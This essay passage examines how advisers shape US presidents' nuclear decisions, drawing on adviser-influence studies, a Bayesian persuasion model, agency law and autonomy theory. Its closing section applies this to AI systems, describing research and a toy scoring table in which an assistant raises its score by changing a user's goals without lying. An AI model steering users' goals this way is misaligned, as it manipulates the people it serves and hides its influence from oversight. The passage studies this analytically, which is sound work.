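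Their cases do not show that rival advice is useless. They chose three in which civilians ended up siding with the military, and Eisenhower decided to stop nuclear testing after he had found scientists who could answer Strauss. Rival advisers can tell a president what is possible, but they help less when the president already knows this and is worried about the damage from a public quarrel.

### Nuclear guidance since 2016

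Later presidents have kept much of the nuclear policy Obama inherited. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that every administration since Nixon's has accepted the basic direction of the 1974 directive. Donald Trump's 2018 review also kept Obama's wording on countries without nuclear weapons.

As vice president, Biden had leaned towards no first use or sole purpose. He became president in 2021, and his 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the "fundamental role" wording. It rejected both policies for the time being as too risky, but retained sole purpose as a goal. That could reflect deference, or a change of belief as China's arsenal grew and Russia threatened nuclear use over Ukraine.

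By 2026 outside advisers were pressing for change in the other direction. In March the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* urged Trump to update the country's nuclear posture and planning because it now faced two nuclear-armed rivals of comparable power and had little prospect of further arms control. It called for immediate decisions so that the government would be ready to carry them out in later years. Brown had given Carter a similar warning about lead times in 1977, when he said that turning new guidance into a war plan would take two years or more.

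## How far advisers move leaders, measured across many decisions

Historians wrote about the hydrogen bomb, NSC-68 and Obama's nuclear reviews partly because advisers seemed to matter in them. Cases chosen for that reason can make advisers look more powerful than they usually are. Measuring advisers' influence across many decisions, including dull ones, reduces that risk, but we learn less about why any one president decided as he did.

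In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), a team of political scientists gathered records of 2,685 presidential meetings from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal sessions of the National Security Council and the rest were less formal. The team split the records into 104,504 uninterrupted statements by 1,134 people and noted every substantive decision. Of the 950 decisions about adversaries, they classed 248 as cooperative and 702 as conflictual, a category that ranged from making a threat or raising military spending to using force.

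### Estimating who was a hawk

The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers, meaning those readier to see threats and to favour force, led presidents to make more conflictual decisions. They judged hawkishness from officials' biographies, because judging it from what officials recommended in the meetings would have meant explaining decisions partly by the arguments made for them.

In 1976, 2,119 prominent Americans answered a survey on foreign policy. The team combined 15 of the questions into a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated how the answers varied with party, education, age, sex and military or diplomatic career, then used the results to predict each official's score. Being a serving military officer raised the score by about 0.15 and being a Republican by 0.09. Being a Democrat or holding a doctorate lowered it by about 0.09. The team adjusted senior officials' scores for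 date, because Democrats were the more hawkish party in Truman's time.

These scores are rough. Among people who took the survey, predicted and actual hawkishness had a correlation of 0.53, so biography accounted for only about 28 per cent of the variation. A Republican with a doctorate, such as Henry Kissinger, scores near the middle because the two traits cancel out. The model was also based on very few diplomats, who made up 28 per cent of the officials but less than 1 per cent of survey respondents. Random errors in the scores usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but a consistent error about diplomats could distort the result in either direction.

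### The effect of a more hawkish group

The team averaged the advisers' scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the least to the most hawkish group of advisers more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. Most meetings differed by much less than that, so the table uses the study's coefficients to show the effect of a difference of 0.1 on the scale, after allowing for the president's own hawkishness, the agenda and other factors.

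| Meetings | Records | Decisions about adversaries | Change in conflictual decisions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,685 | 950 | +35% | +12% to +62% |
| Formal | 791 | 627 | +60% | +21% to +113% |
| Informal | 1,894 | 323 | −3% | −27% to +30% |

The whole effect comes from the formal meetings. Informal meetings produced few decisions, so the estimate for them is imprecise, but the difference between the two kinds of meeting is larger than chance would usually produce. Advisers may have more influence when the full council debates a question. Presidents may also have used formal meetings to approve what they had already decided in private, in which case the hawkish talk did not cause the decision.

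The records also leave out much of the advice in the cases described so far, because they cover only meetings. The Joint Chiefs, for example, made their case for the hydrogen bomb to Truman in writing. Every decision counts equally, so an order for 1,000 missiles counts no more than a stern public statement. Eisenhower's presidency accounts for 44 per cent of the decisions, while many records from the Carter and Reagan years remain secret.

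### Presidents choose their advisers

A president who wants a confrontation can appoint hawks, invite them to meetings and ask them to speak. Hawkish advice and confrontational decisions would then occur together even if the advice had no effect. Lyndon Johnson, for example, shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

Presidents may appoint advisers who already share their views, so the researchers compared meetings held under the same president, and the effect remained. Advisers' hawkishness also varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be surprising if presidents mostly hired people like themselves.

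It is harder to rule out that the results reflect whom presidents chose to invite. The team controlled for the topics on the agenda. They also ran a separate test that did not use the meetings, comparing the average hawkishness each month of the council's principal members, whom a president cannot easily leave out, with American involvement in military disputes. More hawkish principals were still associated with more disputes.

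Evidence also suggests that the meetings involved real deliberation. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' statements asked for information or advice, and participants openly disagreed in 64 per cent.

None of this is as good as assigning advisers at random. A president who is leaning towards force that day can still call on the hawks in the room, and weighting advisers by speaking time would then count the president's own leaning as the hawks' influence. It is reasonable to conclude that advisers had some effect of their own in formal meetings, but the exact percentages are less certain.

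The study found no consistent link between a president's own hawkishness and conflictual decisions. Because it covered only eight presidents, this is weak evidence that their views did not matter.

### What an adviser's office changes

SAC asked for more bombs and the Air Force for more missiles. This fits an idea that the political scientist Graham Allison made famous, that "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this view, diplomats recommend diplomacy and defence officials recommend force because those policies benefit their own organisations.

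An analysis of 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, found little evidence that civilian advisers' positions depended on their department. The State and Defense Departments took similar positions in nearly half of the crises. Defense was more aggressive in 30 per cent and State in 25 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Individuals also switched sides. In 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird supported bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it, but three years later Rogers accepted B-52 strikes on industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong while Laird objected.

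The information advisers gave presidents depended on the office they held. An analysis of 5,404 statements to presidents used a program to sort the text into military matters, such as the number and location of forces, and political ones, such as an enemy government's support at home. State Department officials were about 60 per cent more likely than others to concentrate on political matters.

They also sounded less sure. Words such as "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6 per cent of what they said, against 5.0 per cent for other advisers. Part of the reason is that an enemy's politics are harder to observe than its tanks. During the crisis in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were confident that stabilising the country would take no more than two American divisions. Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that the "loyalties of the troops outside the capital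 are still uncertain".

An adviser's office can therefore affect a decision even when the adviser has no policy to push. A president who hears mainly from the Pentagon will learn more about military forces than about politics, and may become overconfident even if every adviser is honest.

This result does not rule out that SAC or the Air Force promoted their own interests. The comparison of policies left out uniformed officers, and it covered crises, when presidents watch their advisers closely and can dismiss them. Presidents give less attention to budgets and target lists, and more of an organisation's money depends on them.

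### Advice that bends towards the president

Close supervision by a president may discourage officials from promoting their own organisation, but it also gives them a reason to say what the president expects to hear. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* models how this could happen even if the president wants the truth.

In the model, the director of an intelligence agency reports that the Soviet threat is either high or low. Some directors are always right, and others are sometimes wrong. The president can't tell which kind he has and seldom learns the true threat level, so he judges the director partly by whether the report sounds plausible.

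Suppose the president thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the threat is high, that half of all directors are excellent, and that ordinary ones are right 70 per cent of the time. The president expects an excellent director to report a high threat with probability 0.8. For an ordinary director who reports honestly, the probability is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

After a report of a high threat, the president's estimate of the chance that the director is excellent rises from 50 per cent to

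0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.62) = 56 per cent.

After a report of a low threat, it falls to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.38) = 34 per cent.

An ordinary director whose evidence points to a low threat can therefore keep the job by reporting a high one. The temptation is limited by the risk of being proved wrong, which would show that the director is not excellent. The model predicts that hawkish presidents will receive higher estimates than dovish ones. The difference may be greatest where nobody can soon check the estimate.

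Latham tested this on 317 American estimates and forecasts of Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles, comparing them with figures that researchers compiled after the Cold War. Latham measured each president's hawkishness in two ways, from positions on votes in Congress and from speeches on defence made before the president had access to secret intelligence, so the estimates could not have influenced those speeches. When a president was one standard deviation more hawkish, roughly the typical gap between a president and the average, the overestimate was about 60 weapons larger for each type. Forecasts varied more with the president's views than estimates of the current year did, which is consistent with the model.

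The pattern also held before 1977, when new presidents did not routinely replace the director of intelligence, which suggests it was not just a result of hawkish presidents appointing hawkish directors. It also held after controlling for tension between the two countries.

The evidence is still thin, because the 317 estimates come from only seven presidencies. Latham allowed for this when calculating the uncertainty, but the usual method is unreliable with so few groups. Eisenhower also fits badly, because by the speech measure he was the third most dovish of the seven, yet the average overestimate was largest under him, in the years of the supposed missile gap. When Latham measured errors as percentages, the speech measure had a clear effect only with Eisenhower excluded.

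Latham was presenting the work in October 2012. It appears to have remained a working paper with no published reply, so other researchers have probably tested it less than they would a well-known journal article.

Warner, writing in a CIA journal, notes that most research on politicised intelligence concerns distortion that starts with decision-makers' preferences. Fewer studies deal with bias among intelligence officers. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles under Eisenhower look more like bias among intelligence officers, since he doubted that the Soviet Union was so far ahead.

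Analysts can also misjudge what a leader will tolerate. Latham retells how Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found evidence in the 1960s that official counts of guerrillas in one Vietnamese province were too low by a factor of ten. Senior officials shelved his memorandum. When George Carver of the CIA finally gave Lyndon Johnson the higher national figures in March 1968, he thought he had ruined his career, but Johnson thanked him. Four days later, Johnson announced a halt to most of the bombing of North Vietnam and said he would not seek re-election, though Carver's briefing was one of several influences on him that month. Johnson was evidently more open to bad news than his analysts had assumed.

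### Wording and the list of choices

Experiments avoid the problem of leaders choosing their advisers, because the researcher randomly assigns people to different versions of a question. For an epidemic that threatens 600 people, a researcher can describe the same plan as saving 200 or as letting 400 die. People tend to choose this safe plan over a gamble when they read about lives saved, and to choose the gamble when they read about deaths.

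In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks of this type to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Despite their experience in office, the politicians were as prone as other people to common errors of choice, or more so. Wording strongly affected the risks they would take, and they were more inclined than others to keep whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo.

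The second finding applies to how advisers describe the options they give a leader. A leader may choose a plan for 80 bombers more often if 80 is labelled the existing programme and 40 a cut than if 40 is labelled the existing programme and 80 an increase. This effect would add to the advantage that Romer and Rosenthal found a bad fallback gives whoever sets the options, because the label could influence the choice even when the fallback is no worse.

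How far these findings apply to a president is uncertain. The politicians answered short hypothetical questions alone, with no rival adviser to describe the same choice differently, while Eisenhower had months to compare what Teller and Rabi told him. The tasks also did not test officials, whose judgement of an option may depend on how their staff describe it.

### Decisions and goals

These studies measure what advisers said, what leaders chose and how wrong estimates were, but not what leaders wanted. If a president orders 80 bombers after a meeting full of hawks, the meeting study records one conflictual decision regardless of whether he changed a belief, changed a final goal or merely deferred to his advisers. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish presidents who changed their minds from those who had no settled view before the meeting.

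Following a president's decisions after a hawkish adviser left would help only a little in measuring that adviser's influence, because the successor would influence the president too and circumstances would have changed.

Counting the decisions that advisers change cannot detect the effect of intelligence that panders to a president. An estimate that confirms what he already thinks may change no decision and still matter, because an honest one would have changed his mind.

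Even the hawkishness scale mixes beliefs with goals. The survey included a question about whether the Soviet Union was generally expansionist, which is a belief, and another about how important containing communism should be as a goal of American policy. Two advisers could receive the same score, one for fearing Soviet intentions and the other for wanting communism defeated. A president persuaded by the first would have changed his beliefs, while one persuaded by the second would have changed his goals.

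## When an adviser who forms a leader's goals counts as faithful

An adviser who changes a president's beliefs or goals has not necessarily done anything wrong. Teachers, doctors and lawyers change what people want all the time, and people often thank them for it.

American law treats an agent's duty to obey as separate from the duty to be loyal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the rules that courts apply to people who act for others, lists a duty to follow the lawful instructions of the principal, the person the agent acts for, and another to act loyally for the principal's benefit. An agent who talks an owner into a bad sale for the agent's own profit breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the agent then carries out the sale exactly as instructed.

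Fiduciary duties can apply to people who mainly give advice. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (Sitkoff, 2013) says that a financial adviser may be the client's agent whatever label the securities laws attach to the job. An adviser who is an agent is also a fiduciary, and so owes the client loyalty and care. Courts do not enforce these duties on generals, but the distinction between loyalty and obedience still applies well to them.

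It is less clear what a president's adviser should be loyal to, since the adviser may have helped to form the president's idea of what is good for him. One could judge the adviser's loyalty by whether the president now wants the result, whether everything the adviser told him was true, whether the result serves the president's earlier goals, whether he would have made the same choice knowing all that the adviser knew, or whether he reached his decision through a fair process.

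### What the leader now wants

If present endorsement is enough, a general who persuades a president to raise his goal from 40 bombers to 80 is faithful as soon as the president sincerely wants 80. This standard leaves the judgement to the person with the authority to make it. Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn defend that authority in a 2021 article that the National Defense University gives to senior officers. They write that elected civilians get their authority from the Constitution and the laws, not from being wiser, so they have "a right to be wrong". An outsider who insists that the president does not really want 80 bombers is claiming to know the president's mind better than the president does.

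However, the most successful manipulator would also pass. In *Power*, Steven Lukes (1974) criticised political scientists who looked for power only where people disagreed. Some studied who won open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz also studied how powerful people keep issues from coming up, but they thought an observer who found no grievances had to presume that everyone agreed. Lukes replied that the "supreme exercise of power" may be to give people the desires you want them to have, for example by controlling their information, so that no dispute starts. He argued that assuming people without grievances truly agree rules out manipulated agreement by definition. The usual measure of slack has the same defect, because it falls to zero once the president adopts the adviser's view.

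Lukes also thought that institutions can exercise this kind of power without anyone planning it, through habits that keep people from considering alternatives. SAC's neglect of fire damage may be an example.

Defenders of present endorsement can answer that not every influence on a person's wants is sinister, and Lukes agrees. In his definition, one person exercises power over another by affecting that person contrary to his or her interests. A general who teaches the president that the airfields are vulnerable does not do that. But applying this definition requires a judgment about what the president's interests are. Lukes believed that evidence could support or refute such judgments. In practice, the president's advisers are the people readiest to make them, and an adviser who is allowed to serve the president's "real" interests against his stated wishes has an excuse to disobey. Present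 endorsement therefore works better as a limit on advisers, who may not override what the president wants, than as proof that they served him well.

### Whether every statement was true

Honesty is easier to judge because nobody has to decide what the president's real interests are. Advisers know whether they believe what they are saying, and critics can check the statements later. Judging advisers by honesty also leaves the president to draw his own conclusions.

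An adviser can steer a rational president without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run before a judge. To apply the paper's numbers to a president, suppose he puts the probability that an enemy is preparing an attack at 0.3 and will build more weapons only if the probability is at least 0.5. The adviser wants him to build whether or not an attack is coming. The adviser cannot hide or falsify evidence, but can choose the test that produces it.

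The adviser designs a test that always sounds an alarm when an attack is being prepared. When there is no attack, it sounds a false alarm in three sevenths of cases. The probability of an alarm is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Half of that 0.6 comes from real preparations, so after an alarm the president should put the probability of an attack at

0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for him to build. (At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent, but the adviser could break the tie by making false alarms very slightly rarer.) The table compares this test with no test and with a perfect one. A right decision means building if and only if an attack is being prepared.

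| Information | President builds | President decides rightly |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% of the time | 70% of the time |
| The adviser's test | 60% | 70% |
| A perfect test | 30% | 100% |

With the adviser's test, the president builds twice as often as he would if he knew the truth, even though he knows exactly how the test works and why the adviser chose it. He would have been right just as often without the test.

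The adviser can't raise the president's estimate on average. It rises to 0.5 sixty per cent of the time and falls to zero forty per cent of the time, so its average stays at 0.3. But the fall to zero doesn't hurt the adviser, because the president would not have built at 0.3 either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, a persuader can gain when the listener would not otherwise take the desired action and a slight change in belief would not alter that choice.

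A more demanding president gets better information. If he required a probability of 0.75 before building, the adviser could allow false alarms in just one seventh of the other cases, and the alarm would sound 40 per cent of the time. Real presidents are in a weaker position than the one in the model because they seldom know a test's false-alarm rate and their advisers can leave out results.

The model is plausible because government analysts often choose what to measure. The 1953 test on a fire-resistant house produced accurate data on blast, but the data could not show that fewer weapons might be enough. There is no evidence that anyone set up the test to justify a larger force. In the model, the adviser's motive matters only because it explains the choice of test, and an innocent habit could lead to the same choice.

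Supporters of honesty might reply that an honest adviser volunteers what the listener needs to know. Agents already have this duty in law. In *Hustad v. Drives*, a 1923 Wisconsin case about the sale of a farm, the court held that an agent must tell the principal every material fact about the business at hand and must pay for any loss that silence causes. This standard would have required Teller and Lawrence to mention the drawbacks of clean bombs. But it would not by itself stop the adviser in the model, who has already told the president everything.

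### What the leader wanted before

The president's earlier goals are an attractive standard for judging an adviser because the adviser can't alter what the president wanted before they met. Political theorists have looked for a similarly independent standard in elections. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that voters' preferences no longer provide one if politicians shape what their voters want.

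But the standard seems to leave no room for the president to learn from his advisers. If they were still judged by his first number, an adviser who warned him that his airfields were vulnerable would be unfaithful, while one who kept quiet would not.

The obvious solution is to hold only the president's final goals fixed, so that he can revise the number of bombers as his beliefs change. This is enough for most of the nuclear decisions, because there is little sign that presidents changed their final goals.

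Judging advisers by the leader's earlier goals is not enough when they try to improve a final goal. Fermi and Rabi objected to the hydrogen bomb because its existence would endanger humanity as a whole. Suppose that Truman had cared only about Americans and that they had persuaded him to care about everyone else too. They would have led him astray as judged by his earlier goals.

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, the philosopher John Christman (1991) judges the process by which a person came to have a desire, not whether the person would have approved of the desire in advance. People often would not have chosen to fall in love with the person they now love. Christman writes that their autonomy depends on their attitude to how it happened, not to whom they ended up loving. Similarly, a president may adopt a final goal that he would once have rejected and still hold it as his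 own. A change of final goal is a good reason to examine the advice that preceded it, but it does not show that the advice was bad.

### What the leader would have chosen with full information

Suppose instead that an adviser is faithful if the president would have made the same choice knowing everything the adviser knew. The president may then learn as much as he likes, and an adviser who leaves out an awkward fact is unfaithful if it would have changed the decision.

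Agency law uses a similar idea to decide when a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyal conduct. Under the American Law Institute's rules, consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all material facts that the agent knew, or should have known, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The agent may leave out facts that the principal has shown he already knows or does not wish to know. This exception suits a busy president. Truman did not read the analysis behind the hydrogen bomb recommendation, but it was available to him, so his advisers had not withheld it.

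Nobody can observe what a president would have decided with different knowledge. An adviser with 20 years' experience also cannot pass on everything they know in an hour, and much of their influence comes from choosing what to include. The rule about material facts reduces the burden, but the adviser still judges which facts are material.

Evidence of what a president would have chosen with full information sometimes turns up later, when he learns what the adviser left out. Truman noticed that NSC-68 gave no cost, asked for one and withheld his approval. Eisenhower wanted clean bombs in June 1957 but moved towards a halt in testing after hearing from other scientists. Neither case isolates the effect of the new information, because war began in Korea during the first and the Soviet Union suspended its own tests during the second.

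A more basic difficulty is that the adviser in the persuasion model meets the standard while still influencing the president, by deciding what the two of them will find out. Both know how the test works and see the result, so the adviser knows no more than the president, who chooses exactly as he would with all the adviser's knowledge. To catch this influence, the standard would have to cover what the adviser could easily have learned as well as what the adviser knew. A fiduciary's other duties also support this change, since choosing a poor test when a better one is available looks like a lack of care, and choosing it to get one's own way looks like disloyalty.

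### How the leader came to want it

A standard of fair process requires that the president has heard rival advice and would still accept the adviser's influence after learning how it worked. For example, the influence meets the second requirement if the president would still want 80 bombers after learning that the planners had counted only blast damage and demanded 90 per cent certainty, but not if he would feel tricked.

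Christman's theory of autonomy supports the part about disclosure. He imagines a woman whose culture has taught her to be a humble companion to her husband. She moves to a society where she could live independently, but she stays with her husband, who abuses her and tells her she is free to go. Only desires that other people trained her to have restrain her. Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh the values it taught her against reasonable alternatives.

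Christman sets four conditions for a desire to be a person's own:

- The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
- The person did not resist that development, or would not have resisted after paying attention to it.
- Nothing that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, explains the lack of resistance, unless the person freely chose to be exposed to it.
- The person's reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational.

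*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes and examines an earlier version, which also excludes self-deception. Christman uses "minimal rationality" to mean freedom from inconsistency and mistakes in logic, so a president could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about the Soviet Union.

The theory assumes an adult whose childhood was not manipulative, an assumption Christman admits is artificial. A similar problem arises if earlier briefings formed the views a president uses to judge the latest one. When Eisenhower approved guidance for SAC's planners in 1960, the study in front of him had followed SAC's earlier plans.

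Political theorists have reached similar conclusions about elections. In *Rethinking Representation*, Jane Mansbridge (2003) examined politicians who try to please the voters of the next election and may change those voters' minds before it comes. She asks whether they educate the voters or manipulate them. Education, in her sense, works through arguments on the merits and serves its listeners' interests. Her criteria are deliberative, meaning they concern the quality of the discussion, and they apply to the whole political system rather than to a single politician and their voters.

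Researchers have found that people's preferences depend heavily on context, and many have concluded that voters are incompetent. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Lisa Disch (2011) blames the researchers' expectations. She argues that if representatives normally help to form what their constituents want, it is a mistake to demand that they merely respond to existing wishes. She measures legitimacy by the system's "reflexivity", roughly how well it draws out objections from the people whom others claim to represent.

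For a president, this means having someone nearby who has the information and standing to object. Disclosure cannot replace that person. In the persuasion model, the president knows all about the adviser's method and motive but still builds 60 per cent of the time. A rival who could run a perfect test would reduce this to 30 per cent. Rival advice without disclosure is not enough either. In early 1958, Eisenhower knew that his scientists disagreed about testing, but he needed a panel of experts to find out where and why.

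A fair process does not guarantee a good decision, and rival advisers may share the same blind spot. The Army, for example, criticised SAC's plans but produced enormous requirements of its own. Advisers cannot guarantee a good decision either, but they can explain the assumptions behind a number and let opponents reach the president. Historians can also check whether they did so more easily than they can reconstruct a choice that nobody made, because minutes and memoranda often show who spoke and what they left out.

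### The standards applied to the nuclear presidents

The table applies the five standards to the six sets of decisions from 1950 to 2016. The test ban and the later nuclear options each have two rows because different advisers behaved differently. "Earlier goals" means final goals, and "yes" under honesty means no known falsehood.

| Advisers and decision | Present endorsement | Honesty | Earlier goals | Full information | Fair process |
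|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Nitze and Acheson, NSC-68, 1950 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Teller and Lawrence, clean bombs, 1957 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Killian's committee, test halt, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| SAC's planners, first SIOP, 1960 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
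| McNamara, missile numbers, 1961–63 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Kissinger, limited options, 1974 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Obama's senior advisers, 2010–16 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Truman had the arguments against the hydrogen bomb in writing, and given his own inclinations, he would probably have made the same decision with more information. The process was only partly fair because nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's pledge into a proposal and because Truman cut Lilienthal short.

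Nitze is harder to judge, because it is unclear how far the final text of NSC-68 corrected the overestimates of Soviet strength that he had admitted in a draft. By his own account, the officials who signed would have refused if he had stated the cost, so his influence on them depended on withholding it. His influence on Truman probably did not, since Truman had asked for the cost before he approved the paper.

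Teller and Lawrence may have said nothing false, but they left Eisenhower with a misleading idea of what further tests would produce. It is unclear whether their advice served his earlier goals, because he wanted both a strong defence and a slower arms race. No opposing adviser was in the room when he heard them, although Rabi argued the other side four months later.

Later tests weakened the case for the inspection system, but Killian's committee could not have told Eisenhower about results that did not yet exist. Strauss, the Pentagon and later McCone all had the chance to argue against a halt to testing.

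The verdicts on the SIOP are the most doubtful. It is unclear whether Eisenhower wanted the plan or gave way, and his earlier goals fit both a minimum deterrent force and the threat of all-out war. SAC's planners acknowledged among themselves that they counted only blast, though the Pentagon reportedly suppressed a study of the alternative. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower about the omission after the planning was finished but before the plan was approved.

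If Kaysen guessed correctly, McNamara's strategic arguments for the missile totals were not his real reasons. Kennedy had doubts about the totals, so it is unclear whether he endorsed them. But the process was fair in that Kennedy's reviewers had openly questioned the totals too.

Kissinger's memorandum was slightly inaccurate and one-sided, but Nixon had long disliked the existing plans and would probably have signed anyway.

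Obama's case is the only one in the table that clearly fails on present endorsement, yet he gave way knowingly and was better informed than most of the others. Eisenhower, by contrast, was happy in June 1957 with advice that left out much of what he needed to know. A historian who checked only whether the president was content would draw the wrong lesson from both cases.

### Advising without advocating

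The Joint Chiefs told Obama they would publicly endorse cuts only if Russia made similar ones. Many scholars of civil-military relations think officers should avoid pressuring presidents in this way. As Feaver and Kohn state the norm, officers should give candid advice in private, however unwelcome, until they have made their case. They should not move from advising to "advocating" or "insisting", and once the president has given a lawful order, they should carry it out.

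Feaver and Kohn distrust the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have used to describe what they offer. To civilians it can sound like a threat, because "best" implies only one acceptable choice, and a leak would embarrass a president who rejected it. The phrase can also be untrue, as in 2006, when distinguished officers advised George W. Bush both for and against sending more troops to Iraq. Feaver and Kohn also reject resignation in protest. They argue that if generals could threaten to resign, presidents would start to choose them for their pliability and consult them less openly.

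The norm also covers the options that officers present. Feaver and Kohn write that officers undermine good policymaking when they hide or omit options, even ones they are sure are bad ideas. A president is entitled to see a workable version of the course he prefers, if only to learn how hard it would be.

Many officers disagree with the norm. According to Feaver and Kohn, they expect their superiors to press the military's case, and some cite H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty*, a history of the decisions that led the United States into the Vietnam War. These readers think its lesson is that the Joint Chiefs should have stood up to the civilians or resigned. Feaver and Kohn call this a misreading, but the critics have a serious point, because a general who mentions a grave risk once, politely, and then falls silent may leave the president thinking the risk is small. In his study of the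 2007 troop increase in Iraq, Feaver called scholars who worry most about such failures "professional supremacists", because they want above all to ensure the military has an adequate voice in wartime.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Feaver and Kohn want officers to raise awkward questions and to speak forcefully even after the president has signalled which way he is leaning. The dispute is mostly about when officers should stop pressing their case, and no general rule can settle that.

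The norm is also a weak test of faithfulness because much influence involves no advocacy. The adviser in the persuasion model recommends nothing and only reports the result of a test. SAC's officers could leave fire out of the calculations without lobbying Eisenhower. Fermi and Rabi, by contrast, argued openly against the hydrogen bomb, so readers of their addendum could see where they stood and discount it accordingly. A duty to disclose assumptions would cover more of the hidden influence than a ban on advocacy does. It would also apply to civilians such as Nitze, McNamara and Kissinger, whose jobs included arguing for policies.

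### The president as an agent

A president is also an agent of the voters. Feaver and Kohn call the electorate "the ultimate principal", because voters choose and remove the politicians who control the armed forces. An adviser can therefore serve a president faithfully and still help him to fail the public. A president can also pass bad advice on to the voters, as Eisenhower did when he told reporters about clean bombs, a misleading idea he had taken from Teller and Lawrence.

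Congress complicates the question because it is also a civilian authority over the military. Before the Senate confirms them, top officers promise under oath to give Congress their personal professional opinions if asked. This makes the Chiefs' message to Obama easier to defend. If Congress was going to ask for their views on cutting warheads without Russia, they would have had to answer honestly, and warning Obama of their answer was candid. It would have been improper to offer him a different answer in exchange for a different policy.

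Under agency law, someone who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must deal fairly with both and disclose to each the facts that would affect its judgement. Officers cannot follow this rule completely, because they owe Congress their opinions but not a record of the confidential advice they gave the president, which Congress cannot force them to reveal.

The public is at the top of the chain, so a president who yields to the generals because voters trust them is responding to the people he works for. But voters who trust generals on military matters have not necessarily formed a view about 1,550 warheads, and they cannot see the analysis that the generals and the president have seen.

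Voters can control a president by threatening to remove him or by choosing someone who already shares their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Mansbridge's case for relying mainly on selection, which works when the representative has his own reasons for doing what voters want. He still has to account for what he does. In the most demanding form of accountability, which Mansbridge calls deliberative, principal and agent question each other to find out whether they still agree and whether their reasons have changed. A president and an adviser can do this in an afternoon, but voters could not do it with Truman over NSC-68 because the document stayed secret until 1975.

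Presidents shape what the public wants, just as advisers shape what presidents want. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. A creative representative does more than follow instructions, as a delegate would, and may bring out wishes that people did not know they had. If Truman helped to create the public's support for rearmament, that support alone does not show that he served the public well.

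Disch's measure is how open the whole system is to objections. It avoids this circle because it does not depend on what anyone wanted at the start. Nuclear planning does badly on this measure. A voter in 1960 who might have objected to the standard of a 90 per cent probability of severe damage could not have learned that it existed.

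## AI systems as advisers

Researchers who try to align AI systems with people's wishes have mostly tried to reduce slack. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, write that their field often treats alignment as a principal-agent problem. Developers try to narrow the gap between users' real preferences and the preferences the system has learned.

An intent-aligned AI system tries to do what its principal wants, so it would not build 80 bombers for a president who wanted 40. But if its own advice led the president to want 80, intent alignment requires it to build 80. The definition does not determine whether the advice was acceptable.

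Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, regard this as a serious flaw. They argue that a system rewarded for fulfilling people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, even if it never seeks power. In their simulations, truthful and non-coercive systems recommended actions to simulated people and could change those people's goals drastically, even when the systems' influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulations are simple and give little evidence of how often this would happen to real people, but they show that it can happen without lying.

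### Which goal keeps the score

Suppose an AI assistant can change a user's goal. If it leaves the goal alone, the result is worth 6 points by that goal. If it changes the goal, the result is worth 10 points by the new goal but only 2 by the old one.

| Assistant's policy | Score by the original goal | Score by the goal the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the goal alone | 6 | 6 |
| Change the goal | 2 | 10 |

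A designer who scores the assistant by the original goal will prefer one that leaves the goal alone, which scores 6, to one that changes it, which scores 2. If the designer uses the final goal instead, the assistant that changes the goal scores higher, by 10 to 6. Its user is sincerely happier with the result, so asking the user afterwards would not reveal a problem.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general version of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. In the standard model, a single fixed reward function scores everything the system does. They add a variable, *θ*, for the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change it. The reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′ becomes

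*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*),

so the same action can earn different scores from the same person at different times. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

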